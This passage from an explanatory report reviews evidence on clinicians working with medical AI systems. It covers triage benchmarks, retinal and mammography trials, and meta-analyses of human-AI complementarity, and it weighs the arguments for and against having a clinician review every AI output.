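The models may have asked questions more often than the 19.0% suggests, because *CARE-Bench* gives each response a single label, based on the main action it communicates. One ChatGPT-5.5 answer to a dizzy user began with advice to lie down, listed more than a dozen reasons to call an ambulance, and ended with four useful questions. The *CARE-Bench* researchers argue that a dizzy person will struggle to find the next step in such a long answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues are more forgiving of answers that combine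 advice, conditions and questions, because they see them as the opening of a conversation. The two groups disagree about what users do next, which neither study measured.

### Giving the model the nurses' rulebook

Telephone triage nurses choose a written guideline for the caller's complaint and work through its questions, starting with those that would mean an ambulance. The first "yes" decides the disposition. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) built a system that makes GPT-5.2 follow the same procedure with a commercial set of 314 guidelines. The model picks the guideline and answers each question from the nurse's notes, and a fixed rule turns those answers into a disposition.

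| Method, 566 scenarios | Right disposition | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 with the chosen guideline's text | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from giving GPT-5.2 the right guideline to read. The step-by-step procedure added another five points, and it lets a supervisor see which question decided each case.

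The increase from 47% to 95% overstates how much the guidelines improve accuracy in general. The guidelines' publisher wrote each scenario to test a specific question in a specific guideline, so the correct answer was by definition the guideline's answer. GPT-5.2 alone had to choose that answer from many closely related dispositions without seeing the guidelines, which are private. It was right 67% of the time when it only had to choose among five broad levels of urgency. Janiszewski and colleagues, who work for a software partner of the publisher, acknowledge that the test is circular.

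On two sets of vignettes from other researchers, ALLMTS was right only 41% and 58% of the time. Clinical experts thought those vignettes lacked the detail the guidelines require, and ALLMTS can't ask for it. It treats any symptom missing from the notes as absent. This is reasonable for notes from a nurse who has already asked the questions, but dangerous for a message from someone who forgot to mention chest pain.

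### A retinal AI that could read only half the patients

Moorfields Eye Hospital and Google DeepMind developed a model that uses OCT scans, rather than a patient's description, to diagnose retinal disease and recommend how urgently to refer the patient. In an early test by De Fauw and colleagues, its error rate on referrals was 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the hospital's two best retina specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*. The model made no errors on urgent referrals.

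Sharma, Hussain and colleagues tested the model, also called Octane, in the HERMES study (*Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, 2025). Between July 2021 and March 2023, they recruited people whom community optometrists in the UK suspected of having retinal disease. Octane could not process the images from 192 of the 396 participants (48.5%).

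Among the other 204 patients, Octane referred 96% of those who needed a referral but cleared only 20% of those who didn't. It recognised 74% of the urgent cases. Some of these figures are imprecise because the groups were small. The confidence intervals suggest that only about 35 patients didn't need a referral and about 27 needed an urgent one, so Octane probably failed to recognise around seven urgent cases.

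The 96% also leaves out patients whose scans Octane couldn't process. If they needed referral about as often as the rest, Octane identified just under half of the patients who needed referral. A clinic could send the unprocessed scans to a specialist, but it would still need specialists for about half of its patients.

Octane was less accurate than hospital specialists and about as accurate as the optometrists. The fuller report, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), found that Octane's recommendations agreed much better with its own preset referral rules than with the specialists' decisions. Much of its error may therefore come from the rules. A fixed rule refers everyone with a given abnormality, even when it is mild and a specialist might decide that a hospital visit isn't needed.

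Specialists did much better with scans from the same kind of practice. In the main part of HERMES, Sharma and colleagues randomised optometry practices to refer patients as usual or to send the scans to hospital clinicians for remote review. Under usual referral, 24 of the 38 patients referred urgently didn't need to be, compared with 1 of 27 after remote review.

### Why the Hong Kong system did better

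Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema*, report a much better result. Diabetic macular oedema is swelling at the centre of the retina that can cause blindness. Hong Kong screens people with diabetes using flat photographs of the retina, which show swelling poorly, so many patients with suspected oedema turn out not to have it. The trial randomised 276 patients with suspected oedema. Everyone in the control group was referred to a specialist. Patients in the other group had an OCT scan, and the AI's reading was used to help decide who needed a referral.

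| | Referral after photograph alone | Referral after photograph and AI-read scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 139 | 137 |
| Referred | 139 | 54 |
| Had macular oedema | 43 | 41 |
| Referred without having it | 96 (69.1% of referrals) | 13 (24.1% of referrals) |

None of the patients who avoided a referral had the condition. The researchers could be sure of this because, for ethical reasons, every participant saw a specialist in the end.

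The Hong Kong system had a much easier task than Octane because it looked for one condition, while Octane had to judge a wide range of retinal diseases and how urgent each one was. It was also compared with a weaker alternative, referring everyone, so the control group's 69.1% is the share of suspected patients who didn't have the condition. An ophthalmologist reading the new scans would also have avoided many unnecessary referrals, as remote review did in HERMES. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI and how much from the scan.

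The scans were also more suitable than those in HERMES. Before the trial, the researchers ran the AI at a Hong Kong hospital without letting it influence care, and it rejected 7.2% of 1,200 scans as too poor to grade. HERMES used scans from community practices, and its researchers concluded that Octane did not generalise well to that setting.

The Hong Kong system could also mark cases as uncertain. According to the press release from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), the AI identified 39 patients as having the condition and marked 17 as uncertain, and ophthalmologists then decided whom to refer. Since 41 patients had the condition, at least two must have been among the uncertain cases. The AI and the ophthalmologists therefore achieved the perfect detection rate together. But the AI gave a definite answer for 120 of the 137 patients, which left the ophthalmologists with far fewer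 scans to judge.

The team hopes to use the system at every level of care, including primary care, where the condition is less common. About 30% of the trial's patients had the condition, compared with about 7% of all people with diabetes. At the accuracy the system achieved in the silent test, more than half of its positive results in that wider group would be false alarms.

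## When a team beats the AI: results across many experiments

A few experiments could give a misleading picture of how human-AI teams usually perform. In the first large synthesis, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams on average outperformed the human alone, but not whichever of the human or the AI performed better alone. The researchers drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the team.

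The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or quality. To pool them, the researchers converted each comparison into Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation of the scores

*J* is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to overstate differences. Suppose 20 people with an AI average 70% on a test, 20 people without it average 62%, and the standard deviation is 16 points. The eight-point difference is half a standard deviation, and *g* is 0.49 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *g* can't be read as percentage points, because the same eight-point gain would give a *g* of nearly 1 if the standard deviation were 8 points.

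The table also shows a 2026 update by the same researchers, which covers only generative AI. Positive values mean that the team did better.

| Comparison | 2020–2023 experiments | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team and human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team and the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Team and the better partner, where the human was stronger | 0.46 | – |
| Team and the better partner, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | – |

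Teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was the stronger of the two. When the AI was stronger, teams still beat the unaided human by 0.74, more than the overall average. People gained a lot from AI help on these tasks, but the AI alone would have done better.

The comparison is slightly unfair to teams because the researchers compared each team with whichever partner scored higher in that experiment, sometimes by luck. But luck is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as −0.54.

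In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate subtasks in advance. Those teams averaged 0.22 above the better partner, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the advantage may not be real.

Results also depended on the kind of task. Teams did worse than the better partner when they chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as people do in triage and referral, and did better than that partner when they created something open-ended (+0.19). The gain on open-ended tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Writing a management plan is closer to an open-ended task, which fits the earlier finding that physicians and GPT-5.4 each proposed useful actions the other had missed.

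This analysis covered many fields besides medicine, and its participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. Its averages offer a reasonable first guess about a new clinical system, but they are a poor substitute for testing it.

### One experiment in eight measured the AI alone

The 2024 analysis stopped before researchers had published many experiments with chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new papers appear. By late October 2026 it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. Teams now seem to fall further short of the better partner, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily (−0.52 to −0.18 in the new analysis, −0.39 to −0.07 in the first), so there is no good evidence that teams have got worse.

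Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the other 397 can't show whether people improved on the AI. Researchers who do measure the AI alone may tend to pick tasks it is good at, which would make teams look worse than they usually are.

Teams that divided the labour between the human and the AI did better, both against the human alone and against the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because experiments that divide the labour may differ in other ways, and they checked many such associations without correcting for the number of checks. The AI agents also chose the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20.

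### The medical evidence up to September 2026

In 2025, Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output while making their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI finished before the other began.

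LLMs seem to help physicians' diagnoses less than the general averages suggest. In *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025), Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a *g* of 0.20. They have since extended the analysis to 42 studies from January 2020 to June 2026, and Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports a *g* of 0.22. If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with an LLM would outscore about 59% of physicians without one.

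The estimate barely changed as the number of studies nearly tripled, even though LLMs improved enormously over that time. Users may be limiting the benefit of better models, or many of the added studies may have tested old models because studies take so long to publish. The pooled estimate can't distinguish between these explanations. It also compares physicians with and without an LLM, so it doesn't show how far physicians using an LLM fell short of the LLM alone.

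ALLIANCE, one of the newest trials, did measure the AI alone. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based system certified for medical use in the European Union since March 2025. In the trial, 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three difficult rheumatology cases, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. The table combines figures from MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

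| | Prof. Valmed group | Usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% | – |
| First diagnosis right, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Right diagnosis among the top three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 s | 206 s | – |

The physicians matched the AI's performance almost exactly, as people do when they adopt an adviser's answers, and the researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance. But the AI was no more accurate than physicians with a search engine, so adopting its answers only saved them time. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, well ahead of their accuracy.

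Prof. Valmed's score of 33.3% probably means that it got one of the three cases right, so a different choice of cases could have given a very different result. The control group is the most useful part of the design, because physicians in it gained just as much from a second look with ordinary tools. Without that comparison, the rise from 22% to 33% would have looked like a benefit of the AI.

Evidence on remote consultations is thinner. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) found only six eligible studies, none of which showed that AI reduced unnecessary referrals. In one experiment with 121 clinicians, AI advice improved their predictions about strep throat, but they also asked for more confirmatory tests. They tested 30% of the time with a familiar clinical score and 45% or 51% of the time with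 the AI, depending on the type of explanation. The AI's advice in that experiment was always right, so the extra tests mostly reflected distrust. A single reviewer selected and assessed all the studies, and rated the evidence on the main clinical outcomes as low or very low in certainty.

### Assistance that worked, and whether it beat the AI

Physicians improved much more in an experiment by Google researchers, reported in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). Nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases. Each physician could then revise the plan after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web and merged its four drafts. The share of plans that followed the guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%.

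| Type of case | Physician's first plan | After seeing the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic (95 cases) | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general inpatient (52) | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist (53) | 30% | 60% |

The physicians gained most on specialist cases, where they knew least. Fifty-one plans improved by at least one grade, and only six got worse. In one case, the AI suggested starting a thyroid drug before a confirmatory test, and the physician rejected that suggestion but kept the sensible ones.

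The researchers also graded the AI's own plans, and the physicians probably still did worse than the AI. On a set of 3,200 cases built in the same way, the weakest of seven Gemini models followed the guidelines 71.6% of the time without searching the web. The strongest, using the same method of searching and merging drafts, reached 84.6%.

The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Nobody revised a plan without the AI's help, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look, which can help a lot, as the ALLIANCE control group shows. An LLM graded the plans against detailed guideline criteria, and Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that this method can favor longer answers, as it could in the NOHARM study. Most of the improvements came from adding tests, treatments and referrals, some of which a busy clinic might sensibly leave out.

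The same paper describes how a similar kind of help worked with real patients. In a quality-improvement study in primary care, clinicians with an AI system made fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. A later randomised trial of essentially the same system found better records and treatment plans, but no statistically significant drop in the share of patients whose treatment had failed 14 days later.

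A few users outscored their AI in an experiment on rare endocrine diseases. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested PULSE, a medical LLM that searches the research literature, on 82 cases. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case and then saw PULSE's answer. Three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's answer from the start.

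| First diagnosis right | Without PULSE | With PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE alone | 57.3% | – |
| Senior specialist | 65.9% | – |
| Junior specialists, PULSE second | 34.6% on average | 47.6% to 56.1% |
| Junior specialists, PULSE from the start | – | 45.1% to 59.8% |
| Residents, PULSE from the start | – | 48.8% to 62.2% |

All five specialists who answered first improved a lot, but all finished below PULSE. The best resident beat it by only four cases out of 82, and the best of six people will often score well by chance. Residents who worked without PULSE averaged 23.4%, so it almost certainly helped the residents who used it. It is much less clear whether any of them improved on its answers.

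The two groups used PULSE differently. Those who saw it second mostly ended up right and wrong on the same cases as PULSE. Those who had it from the start disagreed with it more, so they more often got cases right that PULSE got wrong, but also more often got cases wrong that PULSE got right. The timing may not be the cause, because the groups were made up of different people and Huang and colleagues report no unaided scores for the group that had PULSE from the start.

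### Who can correct whom

In all of these experiments, the AI advised on every case and the human made the final decision. Other ways of dividing the work each leave different errors uncorrected.

| Design | An AI error survives if | A human error survives if |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises on every case | the human accepts it | the human sticks to it |
| An expert settles disagreements between a first reader and the AI | the first reader makes the same error, or the expert sides with the AI | the AI makes the same error, or the expert sides with the first reader |
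| The AI hands over uncertain cases | the AI is confident | it occurs in a case the AI handed over |
| The AI decides which scans get a second reader | every human reader misses it too | the AI's marks don't prompt a correction, and no second reader catches it |

#### An expert who settles disagreements

Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues simulated this design for ovarian tumours in *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* (2025). They trained image-recognition models on ultrasound scans from 3,652 patients in eight countries, testing each model on scans from a hospital excluded from its training. The AI correctly judged whether a tumour was cancerous in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.6% for expert examiners and 77.7% for less experienced ones. In the simulation, AI support cut referrals to experts by 63% and misdiagnoses by 18% compared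 with current practice.

If the AI and a less experienced examiner made unrelated errors, they would both be right in 67% of cases, both be wrong in 3%, and disagree in 30%. The AI would be right in about 64% of the disagreements, so having an expert settle them would beat the AI alone only if the expert were right more often than that. An expert who was right in 82.6% of them would bring overall accuracy to about 92%.

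The real figure was almost certainly lower, because the tumours that are hard for people tend to be hard for AI systems too, so experts will do worse on disputed cases than on average ones. If current practice had an error rate somewhere between the experts' 17.4% and the less experienced examiners' 22.3%, an 18% cut would lower it to between 14% and 18%. The AI alone was wrong in 13.7% of cases. The design therefore probably saved much expert time and improved on current practice, but probably did not beat the AI alone.

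The examiners in this study judged the scans without seeing the AI's answers. Examiners in a clinic would have to do the same. If they see the AI's answer first and are swayed by it, they will disagree with it less often, and fewer of its errors will reach the expert.

#### An AI that hands over uncertain cases

The AI in the Hong Kong eye-scan trial left uncertain cases to ophthalmologists. This design beats the AI alone whenever clinicians are more accurate than the AI on the cases it hands over, even if they are less accurate overall.

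Suppose an AI would get 90 of 100 cases right. It decides 80 of them alone and gets 78 right. It refers the other 20 to a clinician, and its own answers would have been right on only 12 of those. A clinician who gets 15 of the 20 right raises the total to 93, and one who gets 10 right lowers it to 88. The clinician can't override any of the 78 correct answers, whereas the advised optometrists lost much of their accuracy by overriding correct ones. But nobody catches the AI's two confident mistakes, so the design's safety depends on how reliably the AI flags cases it might get wrong.

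#### An AI that decides which scans get a second reader

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to either this standard double reading or screening in which an AI called Transpara first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the AI's marks on suspicious areas.

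Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
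| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with the AI found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, fell by only 11, and that fall could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next round. Some were probably dangerous tumours caught early, and others may never have harmed the woman.

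This is the strongest evidence that a human-AI team can improve on existing care, because it comes from a randomised trial with real patients. It is not evidence of complementarity, since no group of women had their scans read by the AI alone. The AI also both chose how many radiologists read a scan and pointed out what to look at, and the trial can't show how much each contributed.

A radiologist still looked at every scan and could recall a woman whom the AI rated low-risk, but most scans no longer had a second reader. If the only radiologist reading a scan that scored 5 missed a cancer, nobody else would check the scan.

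### What successful teams have in common

A team of a person and an AI can be more accurate than both of its members only if they make different errors. If the AI is right on 80% of cases, a person who is wrong on the same 20% can't improve on that. If the person is right on half of the cases the AI gets wrong, at least one of them is right on 90% of cases.

PULSE and the physicians who used it made different kinds of errors. Residents left rare inherited conditions, such as Liddle syndrome, off their lists, but PULSE found them. PULSE tended toward more exotic or alarming explanations. It classified an inherited cholesterol disorder as a rarer and more severe form without enough evidence, and could mistake high calcium from prolonged immobility for a sign of cancer. In the teleconsultation review of 461 urgent-care visits, reviewers preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8% and the physician's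 in 11.3%, so physicians still had something to add even though the AI was better overall. However, the reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI, and the study excluded cases in which the AI had low confidence.

When members of a group make different errors, combining their answers can improve accuracy without anyone deciding whom to trust. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 vignettes. Combined diagnoses from several people and several AI models were more accurate than those from people or AI models alone, because the errors of people and models partly cancelled out. Adding even one AI model to a group of people helped, though a hospital could rarely ask several physicians about every patient.

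A clinician and an AI can make different errors when they have different information. In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists gained more from the patient's history, which the AI lacked, than from the AI's reading of the same image. A physician who has met the patient is better able to correct an AI than one who has read only the written summary the AI was given.

The team also needs some way to tell who is right on a given case, but most experiments gave people little chance to learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that in most of them, participants were not told whether their answers were correct. Teams did somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback. Explanations were associated with better results than either partner alone when people also got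 feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. This would make sense if people need to see an AI fail a few times before they can recognise a bad explanation. However, these findings only compare different experiments, and the physicians who saw how every patient fared on a fictitious drug still believed the AI's useless labels.

Sometimes a test can show whether the clinician or the AI is right. The clinicians who distrusted the AI's advice on strep throat ordered more swabs, which cost money and were mostly unnecessary in that experiment because the AI was always right. With a fallible AI, ordering a swab only when the clinician and the AI disagree would catch errors by either, and the clinician wouldn't have to decide whether to trust the AI.

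## The argument for keeping a clinician in the loop

People who use an AI often do worse than the AI alone, so a hospital could reasonably ask why a clinician should review its output at all. Defenders of review usually give some mix of five reasons. Clinicians catch dangerous errors, and they have information the model was not given. Someone has to answer for the decision. Patients want a human to make it, and may have a right to that. Clinicians also need to keep up their skills in case the AI fails.

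The performance gap calls into question the claims about catching errors and knowing more, because both concern accuracy. An experiment that scores the AI alone can refute them, at least for the system it tested. The claim about skills also concerns accuracy, but in a future emergency rather than in today's clinic. The claims about responsibility and consent could hold even if review made decisions slightly worse.

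### Catching dangerous errors

A reviewer can lower average accuracy and still make patients safer, as the nurse who eliminated an AI's under-triage did. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much more harm under-triage does than over-triage. Suppose an AI triages 1,000 patients. Reviewers correct 8 of its under-triage errors, but they introduce 4 new ones and send 60 more patients to urgent care unnecessarily. Accuracy falls by 5.6 percentage points, but 4 fewer patients wait too long for care. The review is worthwhile if under-triaging a patient does more than 15 times as much harm as an unnecessary urgent visit. That is plausible when the patient is having a heart attack, but much less so when the patient has a rash that a doctor sees a day late.

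However, reviewers often add errors of both kinds. The optometrists made about twice as many errors of each kind as the glaucoma model, so no weighting of the two would favour their review.

Defenders of review can reply that it is partly meant to protect patients when the AI fails, which experiments with a working AI don't test. In the heart-sound study, physicians were about 9 points less accurate than the AI when it worked well and 58 points more accurate when all its advice was wrong. At those rates, review would raise average accuracy only if the AI were failing completely more than 13% of the time. A hospital that audits its systems should discover the problem long before failures become that common, but in a hospital that doesn't, the clinician may be the only protection patients have.

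Another reply is that hospitals haven't given reviewers a fair chance. Duke Health's *Comment* describes a commentary that sets four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical way to intervene. These seem necessary, but the experiments suggest that time and authority are not enough. The optometrists could take as long as they liked and always had the final say, but they lacked a way to recognise the cases in which the model fails. Nobody has yet shown how to teach that reliably.

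Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, concludes that clinicians are poorly prepared for the burden of being in the loop, and that performance standards should account for how much clinicians vary. A regulator following this advice would base approval of an AI on both its own accuracy and the accuracy of typical users working with it.

### Knowing what the model was not told

A clinician who meets a patient can see things that a model with only the chart cannot, such as that the patient is grey and sweating, or is unlikely to manage a complicated treatment at home. Most experiments on the performance gap used written cases, which remove this advantage. The NOHARM cases, for example, came from consultations in which even the specialist worked from the medical record alone. The gap could therefore be smaller, or disappear, when the clinician has met the patient.

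One objection is that a hospital could give the model this information. A nurse can type "grey and sweating" into a chat window without needing the power to overrule the model's answer. Clinicians may also know less than they think about what information the AI received. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, warns that a plausible recommendation may rest on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician may have no way to check the inputs.

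People don't always know which facts matter until they see a recommendation. A nurse might not think to mention that a patient's hands shake until the AI proposes a drug the patient would have to inject. This is a good reason to have someone who knows the patient look at a treatment plan, but a weaker reason to have a radiologist who never meets the patient check an AI that has read the same scan and notes.

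### Someone to answer for the decision

Even a very accurate AI will harm some patients. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to identify who is answerable for an important AI-assisted decision, ask a person to reconsider it, understand the reasons for it, and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. This argument does not depend on whether a clinician would have been more accurate than the AI.

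Critics object that naming a clinician may settle who takes the blame without giving that person any real control. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a thyroid scan to be harmless, while an AI marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's reading could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient, and facing possible liability if the AI turns out to be right. The endocrinologist didn't build the system and can't inspect it, but carries the risk either way.

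Keeping a clinician in the loop can also protect a developer from liability for its software's errors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

One reply is to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* would make developers responsible for stating a system's limits and validating its updates, healthcare organisations for testing and monitoring it locally, and clinicians for interpreting its output in light of the patient's situation. Someone is still accountable under this division, but accountability no longer requires a clinician to approve every output. Hospitals, for example, are already responsible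 for laboratory machines even though no doctor checks each result.

### What patients want, and what they may be owed

In a World Endoscopy Organization survey that the gastroenterology paper cites, 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. Many of them may have assumed that oversight makes care safer. If so, their preference depends on accuracy, and some might change their minds about a system that is less accurate when clinicians review its output.

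Some patients may want a clinician involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as to argue with the decision or explain what matters to them. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should be able to decline AI where feasible, question its recommendations, and get a human review. It adds that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative, so a health service would have to keep enough clinicians to provide one.

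This argument strongly supports letting any patient who asks have a clinician make the decision. It doesn't justify having a clinician review every case, because some patients would rather have the more accurate answer, even if no clinician reviews it. To choose, patients need to be told how accurate the AI is with and without a reviewer, and few hospitals have that information.

### Keeping skills for when the AI fails

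The most discussed evidence that AI erodes clinical skill comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths. They compared 795 colonoscopies done before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it afterwards. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

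A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but loss of skill is only one explanation. Margondai and colleagues list the published criticisms. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study's researchers did not report how long the endoscopists spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, and a quicker examination finds fewer adenomas. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly. However, a study of this size could easily miss a real decline in advanced growths, which are much rarer.

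Margondai and colleagues also mention an earlier randomised trial in which the same kind of AI didn't improve detection. That complicates the dependence explanation, though people can come to rely on an aid that does little for them. The Polish study is still the only field evidence of this kind from medicine in their 2026 review. A convincing follow-up would randomise endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it.

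In research on pilots, automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened the pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A clinician who reviews an AI's output needs much the same abilities.

Not everyone in medicine is worried about clinicians losing skills to AI. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, who once feared that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, many of those complications no longer require open surgery. Some diagnostic skills may become unnecessary in the same way, but unlike a surgical technique, an AI can become unavailable during a network outage.

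The decline in Poland, whatever its cause, happened to endoscopists who were in the loop the whole time. Approving or rejecting an AI's suggestions may do little to maintain the skill of finding growths without them. The need for a backup is therefore mainly a reason to have clinicians work regularly without the AI and to test them on that work. The unaided work may have to be frequent, since the endoscopists in the study were still doing some colonoscopies without AI.

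### The case against reviewing every output

If an AI alone makes better decisions than clinicians who review its output, requiring that review will harm patients. Each percentage point of the performance gap means ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. Medical Economics reports the view that physician oversight might soon make AI-assisted care worse.

The case against clinician review holds only if the AI does as well in the clinic as in the experiment, and if the errors that reviewers add are serious. Performance in the clinic varies a great deal between systems. Octane couldn't process almost half of the scans it received from optometry practices, while the Hong Kong system worked nearly as intended. The gap between AI-assisted users and the AI alone may also shrink. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in these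 studies had never used an advanced generative AI, so training might help. The case against review is therefore strong for a system that has performed well on local patients, but weak for one that has done well only on vignettes.

Clinicians also can't review cases as fast as an AI can process them. The optometrists took about 33 seconds per case when the advice came with an explanation, almost as long as without AI. At that rate, reviewing 2,000 outputs a day would take more than 18 hours, and real patients usually need longer than a vignette. Reviewers are unlikely to catch many errors unless they form an independent view of every case, which saves almost no time.

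AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's new role as a "final filter" who often has little insight into how the AI reached its answer. If a hospital buys an AI to relieve overworked staff and then asks the same staff to check everything it produces, they will probably only glance at each output, and a glance is hard to distinguish from careful review in the hospital's records.

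### Separating the work of doctors and AI

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research proposed a different arrangement in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. They argue that radiologists both distrust AI and depend on it too much, and that a clear division of labour would help more than asking both to judge the same image. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* sets out their three models:

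- The AI goes first, for example by assembling the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital allocates cases, so that the AI handles some alone, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could use different workflows at different times. In one example, a trauma centre has the AI read chest X-rays first overnight, but has the doctor read first when teaching residents. Having the doctor read first would also give trainees the unaided practice they need.

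When the AI and the radiologist do different jobs, nobody has to choose between two answers to the same question. The optometrists lost most of their accuracy when making that choice. But errors can still pass from one stage to the next. If an AI-written summary leaves out an earlier cancer, the radiologist has no particular reason to look for it, so someone would still have to check a sample of the summaries against the full records.

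Only the allocation model takes clinicians out of some decisions entirely. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a more specific version, which Rajpurkar proposed based on the experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure.

Rajpurkar and Topol don't recommend complete automation. They want hospitals to run pilots that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes, and they suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use. Their editorial proposes ways to divide work between clinicians and AI, and how well each one works will depend on the task and the AI.

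### What monitoring on the loop would have to measure

Oxipit, a company whose software reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, already has a human on the loop. According to Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, a person regularly audits a sample of the reports. (Hardian Health is a consultancy, and Oxipit is its client.)

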